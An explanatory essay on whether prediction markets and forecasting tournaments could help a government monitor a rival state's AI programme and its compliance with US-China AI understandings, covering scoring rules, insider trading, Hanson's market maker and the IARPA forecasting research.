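# Using information markets to monitor foreign AI capabilities and compliance

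## What prediction markets are and what they would be asked about foreign AI

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Some economists call it an information market, because what traders will pay reveals how likely they think the event is. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British government analysts have tried small internal ones, according to a review in the magazine Asterisk (2026), and the public exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars in bets each month. A government might use such a market to try to learn, from people with relevant knowledge, what a rival state's AI programme can do and whether the rival keeps its promises about AI.

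### Contract, price and settlement

In the simplest case, the contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on whether a certain laboratory will release a new model by 30 June costs 40 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to get back 60 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 20% sells, or buys the opposite contract, which pays if there is no release by then, and this pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side sees enough profit to justify risking more money, which is why people read 40 cents as a probability of about 40%. In practice, the highest price a buyer offers differs from the lowest a seller accepts, and analysts usually take the midpoint.

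A contract's price is only a rough estimate of the event's probability. Traders' money is tied up until the contract pays, fees cancel out small gains, and a rich trader moves the price more than a poor one with the same opinion. The estimate also depends heavily on liquidity, meaning how much money people can trade before the price moves far. In a market with little money in it, a few hundred dollars might move the price from 10 cents to 30, and the new price might reflect one person's whim. Some sponsors therefore supply a market maker, a person or formula always ready to trade. The market maker's losses are in effect the sponsor's subsidy to traders who know more.

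Settlement is the decision on whether the event happened and who gets the money. The contract names a source or a judge for this in advance. For a public release, the source might be the laboratory's website, but the contract's writer has to decide beforehand whether a preview for two hundred selected customers counts as a release.

If prices are good probabilities, events whose contracts cost 70 cents should happen about 70% of the time. Testing this requires many contracts, because any single event either happens or doesn't. The Asterisk reviewer started from about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, from January 2024 to March 2026, and kept 6,797 that could be useful to somebody. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, those with heavier trading tended to be more accurate. Among shorter ones, the reviewer found no statistically significant relationship. Most of the money was in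 other kinds of markets, and sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume.

The same review concluded that prediction markets were useful for monitoring known risks but did not detect new ones, because a story must already be quite large before enough traders turn up to make the price informative. That is a problem for anyone who wants to watch a secretive programme. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets drew an average of only $8,000 each. One of them, on whether German cases would pass a stated level in the last days of 2021, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron wave, and cases then passed that level. The reviewer runs a company that provides AI forecasters, which compete with markets, so readers should discount the broader verdicts a little, though the trading volumes are a matter of record.

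### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities rather than trade, and revise them as news comes in. The organiser scores the forecasters for accuracy and can also combine their forecasts into one probability, a method called a prediction poll.

The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives the laboratory's release an 80% chance. If the model comes out in time, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average over many questions is worse than 0.25 would have done better by shrugging. (Some organisers also add the squared gap for the "no" side, which doubles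 every number, and one has to check which version they use before comparing scores.)

Why square the gap? Because it makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, she should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The probability she states, *q*, doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals her actual belief, *p*. So she does best by stating what she believes. If she were scored on the unsquared gap between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

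A tournament and a market also attract different people. Tournament organisers reward good judgement over dozens of questions, so somebody who holds one secret improves only one score and gains almost nothing. In a market, the same person can earn as much from that secret as liquidity allows. Tournament organisers also normally know who made each forecast, while a trader may be able to hide behind an account name. A tournament therefore seems better suited to gathering knowledge that is scattered through public documents and takes skill to put together. When the knowledge a government wants is held by a few people who have signed secrecy agreements, a market at least gives them a reason to act on it, whether or not that is desirable.

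### What a government wants to know

A state monitoring a rival's AI wants to know how much computing capacity the rival has, including how many advanced chips there are, which data centres hold them, and how much electricity is available to run them. Capacity limits how large a model the rival's laboratories can train and how many copies they can run. The state also wants to know how strong the rival's best models are, including unreleased ones, and when the next ones will come out. It also wants to know about military uses, from logistics software to systems that pick targets, and about secret training, where a laboratory or ministry builds a powerful model without telling anyone.

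A market could handle some of these questions much more easily than others. Release dates are simple, since a release is public by definition. Model strength is manageable for released models, which outsiders can test. For computing capacity, the market would have to rely on someone's estimate. Military use and secret training are harder still, because the only people who can confirm the answer work for the state that is hiding it. Unfortunately, these are also the subjects a government has the fewest other ways to learn about.

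### What there is to comply with in December 2026

A state can comply only if it has promised something. The United States and China have so far made few promises to each other about AI, and those are loosely worded.

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held a first session in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington later that month gave the talks a formal standing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item, on AI, lists a China-US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with its next session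 in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese text alongside the White House's, which is almost the same but uses "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and "by November" instead of "in November".

Neither part limits what a laboratory may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, stressed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that, as part of the plan, the two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week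 later the governments had still not explained in public who would staff the line or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on AI. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected international rules. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two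 presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has published a text, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out on 28 November that neither had explained how the understanding would work. There seems to be no public record that the November session of the dialogue took place. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so some of this may change soon.

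Either state could breach its commitments by skipping a meeting, but everyone would notice that without a market. It could also keep quiet about an incident, but with no public threshold for what counts as one, outsiders could not tell whether its silence was a breach. A breach of the military understanding would be even harder to identify, since a human who presses "approve" four hundred times an hour is still involved in some sense.

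Export controls are unilateral American rules rather than part of an agreement with China. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the limits again shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, one of the strains that analysts list in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A Chinese company that obtains such chips through a middleman may be evading American law, but Beijing has not broken a promise. A market on chip smuggling might interest customs officers, but it would not check compliance with an agreement.

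Some proposals call for the United States and China to slow down together. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, is the rational choice for each state. If the two governments acted on that argument, they would have to write down a limit and a way to check it. They have not done so, and they have no binding AI treaty, so any use of a prediction market to monitor compliance is a plan for a future agreement.

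Under such an agreement, a market would have to add something to the usual means of monitoring, that is, of gathering evidence on what a state is doing. Satellites photograph data centres, cooling equipment and power lines. Sales and customs records help analysts count chips. Intelligence services intercept messages and recruit human sources. Inspectors can look at the machines where the other side admits them. Satellite images can show that a building exists and roughly how much power it could draw, but they reveal little about what anyone is training inside it, and inspection is the method states resist most. Negotiators have often failed to secure verification, which means judging from the evidence whether a state keeps an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and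 the Soviets would accept three at most. The resulting treaty did not ban underground tests.

### Two contracts and four positions

Two invented contracts make the difficulties easier to handle. State X is the rival.

**Contract A** pays 1 dollar if a laboratory in State X publicly releases, by a given date, a model that scores above a stated level on a named benchmark (a standard test for AI models).

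**Contract B** pays $1 if a named panel finds by a given date that State X secretly trained a model above an agreed limit.

Markets similar to Contract A already exist. Asterisk counts dozens of AI markets with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a given date. Their weakness is the source used to settle them. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI relies on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and according to the review, experts do not consider Arena a credible measure. A government could presumably choose a better test.

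No existing contract resembles Contract B, because it needs a limit, such as a cap on the computation used to train one model, and a panel, and neither exists. Contract B pays only if the panel finds a violation, so if State X trains a model in secret and the panel doesn't discover it in time, everyone who bet on cheating loses. A price of 5 cents could mean that traders think State X is honest, or that they think it hides violations well.

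People hold four main positions on whether a government should run contracts like these. Some would let insiders trade, including people who work in the secret programmes, because a price can reflect only what the traders know. Others would rely on forecasters with a record of accuracy, who can work out a good deal from public facts without anyone betraying a secret. A third group objects on moral grounds, because they think a government should not invite people to profit from harm. US senators attacked a Pentagon plan for a market on Middle Eastern events on these grounds in 2003. A fourth group objects on security grounds, because an enemy can read a price as easily as the market's sponsor can, and insiders have already bet on military operations before they happened.

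## The case for letting insiders trade

If no one who works in State X's laboratories trades Contract B, its price will reflect news reports, satellite photographs and guesswork, most of which the sponsoring government already has. Some economists would therefore prefer to let insiders trade. Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who published his first proposal for information markets in 1990, has argued this most persistently. *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, a 2008 article in *Science* that he wrote with the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow and twenty others, asked American regulators to allow small markets of this kind. In 2006 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (vol. 50, no. 4) published Puong Fei Yeh's proposal for markets within the American intelligence agencies.

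None of them proposed paying foreign officials to bet on their own government's secrets, but the case for doing so extends their reasoning. It assumes that relevant knowledge is spread among many people, that those who have it will trade if they can profit, that their trades move the price, and that the sponsor can read the price without recruiting or naming anyone.

### From scattered knowledge to a price

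Companies face a milder version of the problem. Executives want to know when a project will finish or what a competitor will do next, and their employees know the answers, as Hanson (2007) observed in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*. Sending employees a form doesn't reveal what they know, because their knowledge gives them an advantage over colleagues and they can lie. Knowledge of a secret training run would probably be scattered in much the same way. A buyer in State X knows about an odd order for chips, a technician knows that one building draws far more power than its official purpose needs, and a researcher knows how well the model performs. Perhaps nobody outside a small committee knows all three.

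Yeh's example was the aluminium tubes that Iraq bought in 2001. American analysts disagreed sharply over whether Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium, but Colin Powell included the claim that it did in the case for war he presented to the United Nations in February 2003. Yeh imagined a contract on the tubes, open to analysts in all fifteen intelligence agencies of the time, which closed that month at 46 cents. He made the price up, so it isn't evidence of what a real market would have shown. He argued that an analyst who doubted the uranium claim could have sold the contract and lowered its price, whereas in a written estimate her objection might end up in a footnote that nobody reads.

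Yeh's traders, however, were American officials. The Lowy Institute's *Wanna bet?* also argues for in-house markets at intelligence agencies and diplomatic services. Such a market can only combine what a government's own staff know. If none of them knows about the training run, the sponsor has to let in people who do. Yeh thought outsiders might know things that officials don't, but hesitated because a public contract might also show an adversary what the agencies were interested in.

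According to Hanson, only a few insiders would have to trade, since a market needs just enough volume to tempt some of the people with relevant information. The sponsor does not have to find these insiders, because people who know they are badly informed tend to stay away, and those who don't know it lose money and leave.

Insiders do seem to trade when they can make a lot of money. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a suspected Google insider who won 22 of 23 bets on Polymarket and turned $3 million into $4.15 million in under a day. An anonymous trader made roughly $300,000 by correctly predicting four pardons that President Biden would issue before he left office, according to Roytburg's *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (2026). OpenAI reportedly fired an employee for using its confidential information on such markets (Gizmodo,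 *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired), but an engineer in State X would risk much worse than losing her job.

Hanson's evidence that informed trading produces good prices comes mostly from comparisons with other methods. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) reports that markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and that the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on US presidential elections, were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. In these markets many people each knew a little about something that would soon be public, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a market would price a secret known to a dozen people. The 1986 *Challenger* disaster is a somewhat closer comparison. Hanson cites research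 finding that share prices pointed to the company responsible before the official panel identified it, although traders may have worked it out from public knowledge of who made which part.

Insider trading appeals to governments because it lets them get information without recruiting sources. An intelligence officer has to find a source with access, judge whether she is honest, pay her and keep her out of prison. The sponsor of a market posts a price and waits, and need never learn who moved it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty, relies on whistleblowers instead, and offers protection, incentives and assistance to people who give the treaty's agency evidence of dangerous AI activities. A trader may be able to stay hidden, unlike a whistleblower, but gives the sponsor only a price, with none of the documents a whistleblower can bring.

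### Accurate prices or many traders

Securities law forbids most insider trading, but Hanson argues that information markets should welcome insiders because these markets have a different purpose. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg. Ordinary investors lose on average when they trade with someone better informed, a problem economists call adverse selection, and the prospect of losing discourages them from trading at all. In the Cato Institute podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explains that American regulators decided long ago that having many people buy shares mattered more than having accurate share prices. A government that sponsors Contract B doesn't care how many people own the contract, but it badly needs the price to be right.

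Others accept at least part of this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) argues that a better forecast benefits everyone, not just the trader who profits from it. Rose's *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?* (2026) grants that insiders give these markets an advantage over conventional predictors, but calls insider bets on a war "ethically repulsive".

Hanson acknowledges that many insiders have promised to keep secrets, but he compares prediction markets with journalism, where an organisation may use contracts to keep its staff quiet and reporters may still try to get the story. He told Roytburg that any law barring government employees from trading should, by the same logic, bar them from talking to reporters. The comparison is imperfect because an automatic market, unlike an editor, cannot hold back a detail that would get somebody killed. *Different Markets,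 Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) instead proposes letting lawfully informed traders trade but excluding contracts that tempt people to disclose confidences, a description that fits Contract B.

Hanson wants to balance an organisation's interest in secrecy against everyone else's interest in finding out. A sponsor that sets up a market to uncover a rival's AI secrets has little reason to respect the rival's interest in secrecy. But the sponsor's own laboratories have secrets too, and State X could open its own market to uncover them.

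There is also the practical objection that insiders drive everyone else away. Dubach likens this to the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less, the owners of good cars stop selling, and the market shrinks. On an exchange, market makers who fear insiders widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, uninformed traders leave, and the loss of liquidity cancels out whatever accuracy the insider's trade added.

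Hanson replies with a rule from poker, that a player who can't spot the fool at the table is the fool and should leave. He is content for such traders to go, and told the Cato Institute that fewer people will trade but prices will be more accurate. For company shares, he has also suggested a milder remedy, in which well-informed traders announce their trades in advance, perhaps by an hour, so that others can avoid trading against them. That might suit executives, but not someone hiding from State X's security service, because an official would first have to classify her as well informed.

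The poker rule leaves a gap in the argument, because an insider's profit has to come from somebody. Suppose Contract B trades on an ordinary exchange without a subsidy, and a few hobbyists have offered to sell 200 contracts at 12 cents, 300 at 15 cents and 500 at 25 cents. An insider who puts the chance at 90% buys all 1,000 for $194. She gains $806 if the contracts pay out, and her expected profit is $706. Hardly anyone would betray a state secret for that. Her profit could be even lower, since the hobbyists might withdraw their remaining offers once somebody began buying, reasonably suspecting that the buyer knew something.

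Other kinds of trader are unlikely to fill the gap. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* notes that people join such markets either to speculate or to insure themselves against a loss, and that firms have so far shown too little demand for this kind of insurance against AI's effects on work. Contracts with distant dates attract even less money, because traders want at least the interest they could safely earn elsewhere. Few people seem likely to buy Contract B as insurance.

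Somebody has to be the fool at the table, and the sponsor can volunteer.

### Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule

Kalshi and Polymarket earn their money mostly from traders, so they offer markets on subjects that traders enjoy. Hanson would rather have the people who want information pay for it by subsidising markets on their own questions. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes a formula for this, which acts as an automatic market maker when many people trade and as an ordinary scoring rule when only one person does. The single-trader case matters for questions about a secret programme, because the sponsor may only ever attract one informed trader.

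The formula starts with the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a single forecaster. She receives a payment of a constant plus *b* ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, and *b* is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. As with the Brier score, her expected result is best when she reports the probabilities she actually believes.

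Hanson then lets any number of people share one forecast. Anybody may replace the current probability with a new one. She will receive the score for her own number, on condition that she pays the score for the number she replaced. The constants cancel out, so a trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* gains

*b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens, and

*b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not.

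If she raises the price, the first amount is positive and the second is negative, so she profits if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. In effect, she is buying from a machine that charges slightly more for each contract than for the last, so she needs no other trader to take the opposite side.

How far should she move the price? If she believes the chance is *q*, her expected profit is

*b* [*q* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))].

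As she raises *r*, this changes at the rate *b*(*q* − *r*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is positive while *r* is below *q* and negative once *r* is above it. She therefore does best by moving the price exactly to *q*, her honest belief, and stopping there. Her expected profit is then

*b* [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

The part in brackets is the relative entropy of *q* from *p*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when she agrees with the current price, and it grows as she disagrees more, so the sponsor pays most for knowledge that would come as a surprise. (All this assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. A cautious person would stop short of *q*.)

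The sponsor's loss does not grow with the number of traders. Suppose one trader moves the price from 10% to 30% and another moves it from 30% to 90%. If the event happens, each gains *b* ln 3, and together they gain *b* ln 9, the same as one trader would have gained by moving the price from 10% to 90%. For a given outcome, the sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and closing prices. The most the sponsor can lose is therefore *b* ln(1/*p*) if the event happens, or *b* ln(1/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where *p* is now the opening price.

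### Contract B with a subsidy

In this example, Contract B opens at a price of 10%, with *b* set at $100,000. An insider in State X is 90% sure that the panel will find a violation by the date, so she buys contracts until the price reaches 90%. The first contract costs her 10 cents and the last 90 cents, and she buys about 439,400 of them for a total of about $219,700. The table shows the results.

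| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Her stake, which she loses if the panel finds no violation | about $219,700 |
| Her gain if the panel finds a violation | about $219,700 |
| Her expected profit | about $175,800 |
| The sponsor's greatest possible loss | about $230,300 |

Her expected profit is roughly 250 times what the hobbyists' market offered her. The sponsor would lose the full $230,300 only if traders pushed the price to nearly 100% and the panel then found a violation. If the panel found nothing, the sponsor would lose at most about $10,500. If the opening 10% was the sponsor's honest estimate, its expected loss is at most about $32,500, which is small for an intelligence budget.

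Either of two problems could ruin the bargain. The first is that Contract B pays only if the panel finds a violation. If the insider is certain of the violation but thinks the panel has only a 30% chance of finding it in time, she moves the price to 30% and expects a profit of about $15,400.

She also needs $219,700 in cash. With only $20,000, she could lift the price to about 26%, though she would still gain about $96,800 if right. The sponsor might try to tempt her with a larger subsidy, but that makes the price harder to move. With *b* at $1 million, her $20,000 would gain her about $164,000 if she is right but lift the price from 10% to just 11.8%, which an observer could easily mistake for noise. Other traders might notice and follow her, as Hanson believes they often do in stock markets, but they would have to guess that she knew something.

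A limit on stakes has a similar effect. Arrow, Hanson and their co-authors suggested capping each person's deposits at perhaps $2,000 a year. In the original market, with *b* at $100,000, an insider with $2,000 could again lift the price only to 11.8%. Their proposal suits a university or a company that wants to combine the opinions of many people making small bets. A market where one frightened engineer can move the price by herself has to allow much larger bets, which their article doesn't really support.

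### Proposals to expose what AI developers are doing

A few people have proposed using markets to reveal what happens inside AI companies. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short forum post on GreaterWrong, says they would probably help the public and policymakers follow events inside the labs, because they gather public information and draw out private information from insiders. The post raises the possibility of subsidising the most important markets. It also lists doubts. A market might leak dangerous information, or people might behave worse if they expected leaks. Traders who see a substantial chance of human extinction, or of losing their property in the upheaval, may not price contracts in the usual way, because winnings would be of little use to them in those cases. Employees who already have better information and AI trading tools might just get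 richer.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* also asks for well-funded contracts on AI capabilities, alongside contracts on jobs, to forecast how quickly AI will change work. If traders expected capabilities to progress rapidly but employment to change slowly, that difference would be informative.

Neither is aimed at a foreign state, and nobody seems to have published a proposal for a market on a foreign government's hidden AI programme. The most similar projects covered other foreign events. One was DAGGRE, which ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and was funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that it had around 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month. DAGGRE did not pay users for performance, so a foreign official with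 a secret would have earned nothing extra by trading on it.

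## The case for skilled forecasters: the IARPA programmes

DAGGRE was one of five university teams in an IARPA contest to find the best way to forecast world events. The winning team recruited volunteers who worked from public information, and paid them the same regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. Its results are the main evidence for people who think a government can do without insiders. They argue that agencies often have enough facts but lack good judgement about them, and that agencies can fix this by finding good forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts.

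In Statecraft's interview *How to Predict the Future*, Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, treats each person's estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a systematic bias. Averaging many estimates cancels most of the random error. If a hundred people estimate how much power a data centre draws, and their random errors are independent and typically 20 megawatts, the error in their average will typically be only 2 megawatts. Averaging also removes some of the bias if people use different sources and think in different ways. But it can't correct a mistake that everybody makes. If State X has falsely registered the data centre as a weather-forecasting centre and every forecaster believes it, the average will be wrong too.

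### Training, teams and superforecasters

IARPA ran a forecasting contest called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) from 2010 to 2015 and scored every team in the same way. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock had already spent two decades scoring predictions about world events and had found that many were hardly better than chance.

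*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two forecasting years, from September 2011 to April 2013. The project began with 2,246 participants. Most were men, three quarters were American, and their average age was 36. All had a university degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests, which probably deterred people who were only mildly curious. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that these participants, though not employed as forecasters, were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

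A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012; he resigned in November 2011. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked during that time. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of working, so their findings about how to forecast are better supported than most claims on the subject.

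Some forecasters took about 45 minutes of training in probability. They learned to start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. For Berlusconi, a forecaster might first count how often Italian prime ministers had left office within any four-month period before considering his troubles in parliament. The training also warned against overconfidence and against looking only for evidence that supports a first guess. Trained forecasters were more accurate in both years. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that over four years of tournaments, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

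Other forecasters joined teams of up to 25 people, later 15, who shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. They were more accurate than people who worked alone, even when those people could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak.

After the first year, the project named its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that their scores did not do so in either of two consecutive years.

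The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for forecasts made early, midway and late while a question was open. ACE used the doubled version of the score, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
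| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week a question was open, untrained people working alone did barely better than chance. Superforecasters were about as accurate in that first week as the untrained group was in the last. For a government, that could mean weeks or months of extra warning. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the raw averages aren't perfectly comparable, but superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the researchers corrected for this.

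All 60 forecasters were put into elite teams, so it is unclear how much of their success came from selecting good forecasters and how much came from having them work together.

### Combining the forecasts

The project then had to combine hundreds of forecasts into one probability. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how it did this in its fourth and last year. The researchers first dropped old forecasts, keeping only the most recent 20% for the ordinary teams. They then gave more weight to people who had good records, revised often, spent more time on the site or had done well in the entry tests. The most accurate ordinary forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one.

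Finally, they pushed the weighted average *p* away from 50% with the formula

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *a* is a number they had fitted to earlier years' results. For the ordinary teams *a* was 1.5, which turns 70% into 78% and 90% into 96%. This looks like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose three forecasters each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each cautiously answers 70%. Someone who knew all three pieces would be more confident than any of them, yet their plain average is still 70%.

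Choosing skilled forecasters mattered more than how their forecasts were combined. On the fourth year's 136 questions, small groups of superforecasters had Brier scores (lower is better) about 21% lower than crowds three times as large. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' team forecasts was 15% better than the full aggregation method applied to the ordinary teams.

The project also ran play-money prediction markets, which did about as well as polls. Superforecasters scored 0.156 in the poll and 0.173 in the market, while everyone else scored 0.203 in the poll and 0.215 in the market. These differences are small enough to be chance. In the third year, the researchers had randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders to either a market that used Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule or an ordinary exchange where traders dealt with each other. Prices were more accurate in Hanson's market,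 especially on questions with few traders, the situation he had designed it for.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler put the Good Judgment Project's margin over the four rival teams at 35 to 72%. They work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but nobody seems to dispute that the project won comfortably. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project also beat the simple average of the crowd.

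### The classified market

American intelligence analysts meanwhile had their own market, much like the one Yeh had proposed in the CIA's journal. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) tell its history in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. In 2010 IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded in points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020.

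In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared this market with the agencies' written reports. This was awkward because a report normally contains phrases such as "we cannot rule out" where a forecaster would put a number. The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports on more than 30 regions. In their invented example, a report warns of violence between two groups, and the question becomes whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within one week before 1 January 2014. Five experienced analysts read the reports and wrote down the probability each report seemed to imply. Traders on the classified market answered the same questions.

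The market's prices had a mean absolute error of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 41.6 for the probabilities that analysts inferred from the reports. The traders had more recent information because their questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but this probably explains only part of the gap. The market's lead was smaller when the delay was longer, and when the five analysts adjusted their probabilities for recent events, their mean error fell only to 39.4 points.

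Neither method was impressive. Of the 15 events the market put at between 60 and 80%, only four happened. The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their numbers differed by 50 points or more, so officials could presumably have interpreted such reports in very different ways.

The psychologist David Mandel reanalysed the same data in 2019 and concluded that Stastny and Lehner had mostly measured the readers' own forecasting rather than the accuracy of the reports. Each reader had written down her own forecast before opening the report, and it is hard to set such a number aside a few minutes later. The readers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they then took from the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were accurate also interpreted the reports in ways that made them look accurate.

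Mandel then compared the readers' own forecasts with the market's prices, a comparison Stastny and Lehner had not reported, and found no significant difference in accuracy. An analyst working alone did about as well as a market with several hundred regular traders, and marginally better after reading the report and revising her forecast.

The reports also did worse than the readers' own forecasts on Brier scores, where lower is better. On the single scale, the readers' own forecasts averaged 0.194 and their readings of the reports averaged 0.252. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Individual readers' own forecasts ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the result also depended heavily on which five people the researchers recruited.

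Mandel's argument seems stronger. The data suggest that an explicit number is better than one that someone has to extract from vague prose, but they don't show that a market is better than an experienced analyst who is asked for a number. Mandel didn't rule out that markets help. He wanted the agencies to give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, which would be easy to arrange if the agencies allowed it.

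### What "30% better than analysts" compared

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional analysts who could read secret intelligence. It goes back to a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013, which put the margin at about 30% and cited an unnamed participant in the project. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) repeat the claim without the number in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, writing that forecasters with only public sources "outperformed intelligence analysts" on the same questions. Atanasov and colleagues make a similar claim about elite forecasters, citing a study by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and his co-authors.

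As Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain, Goldstein and his co-authors studied 139 questions that ran between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. For each question, they compared the price on the classified market with a single probability that a formula had computed from the forecasts of everyone in Good Judgment's polls, superforecasters and ordinary members alike. The formula's probabilities were 34.7% more accurate. Nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and Good Judgment has no data that would allow it.

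The two sides differed in both people and method. A formula combined the outsiders' forecasts, while the analysts traded contracts for points and the contract price served as their collective forecast. If the formula was better than the market at combining opinions, the outsiders could have won even if they knew less and judged no better. There is some evidence against this explanation. In the following year, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the formula's. But that market had different traders and questions, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admit that the data allow no closer comparison.

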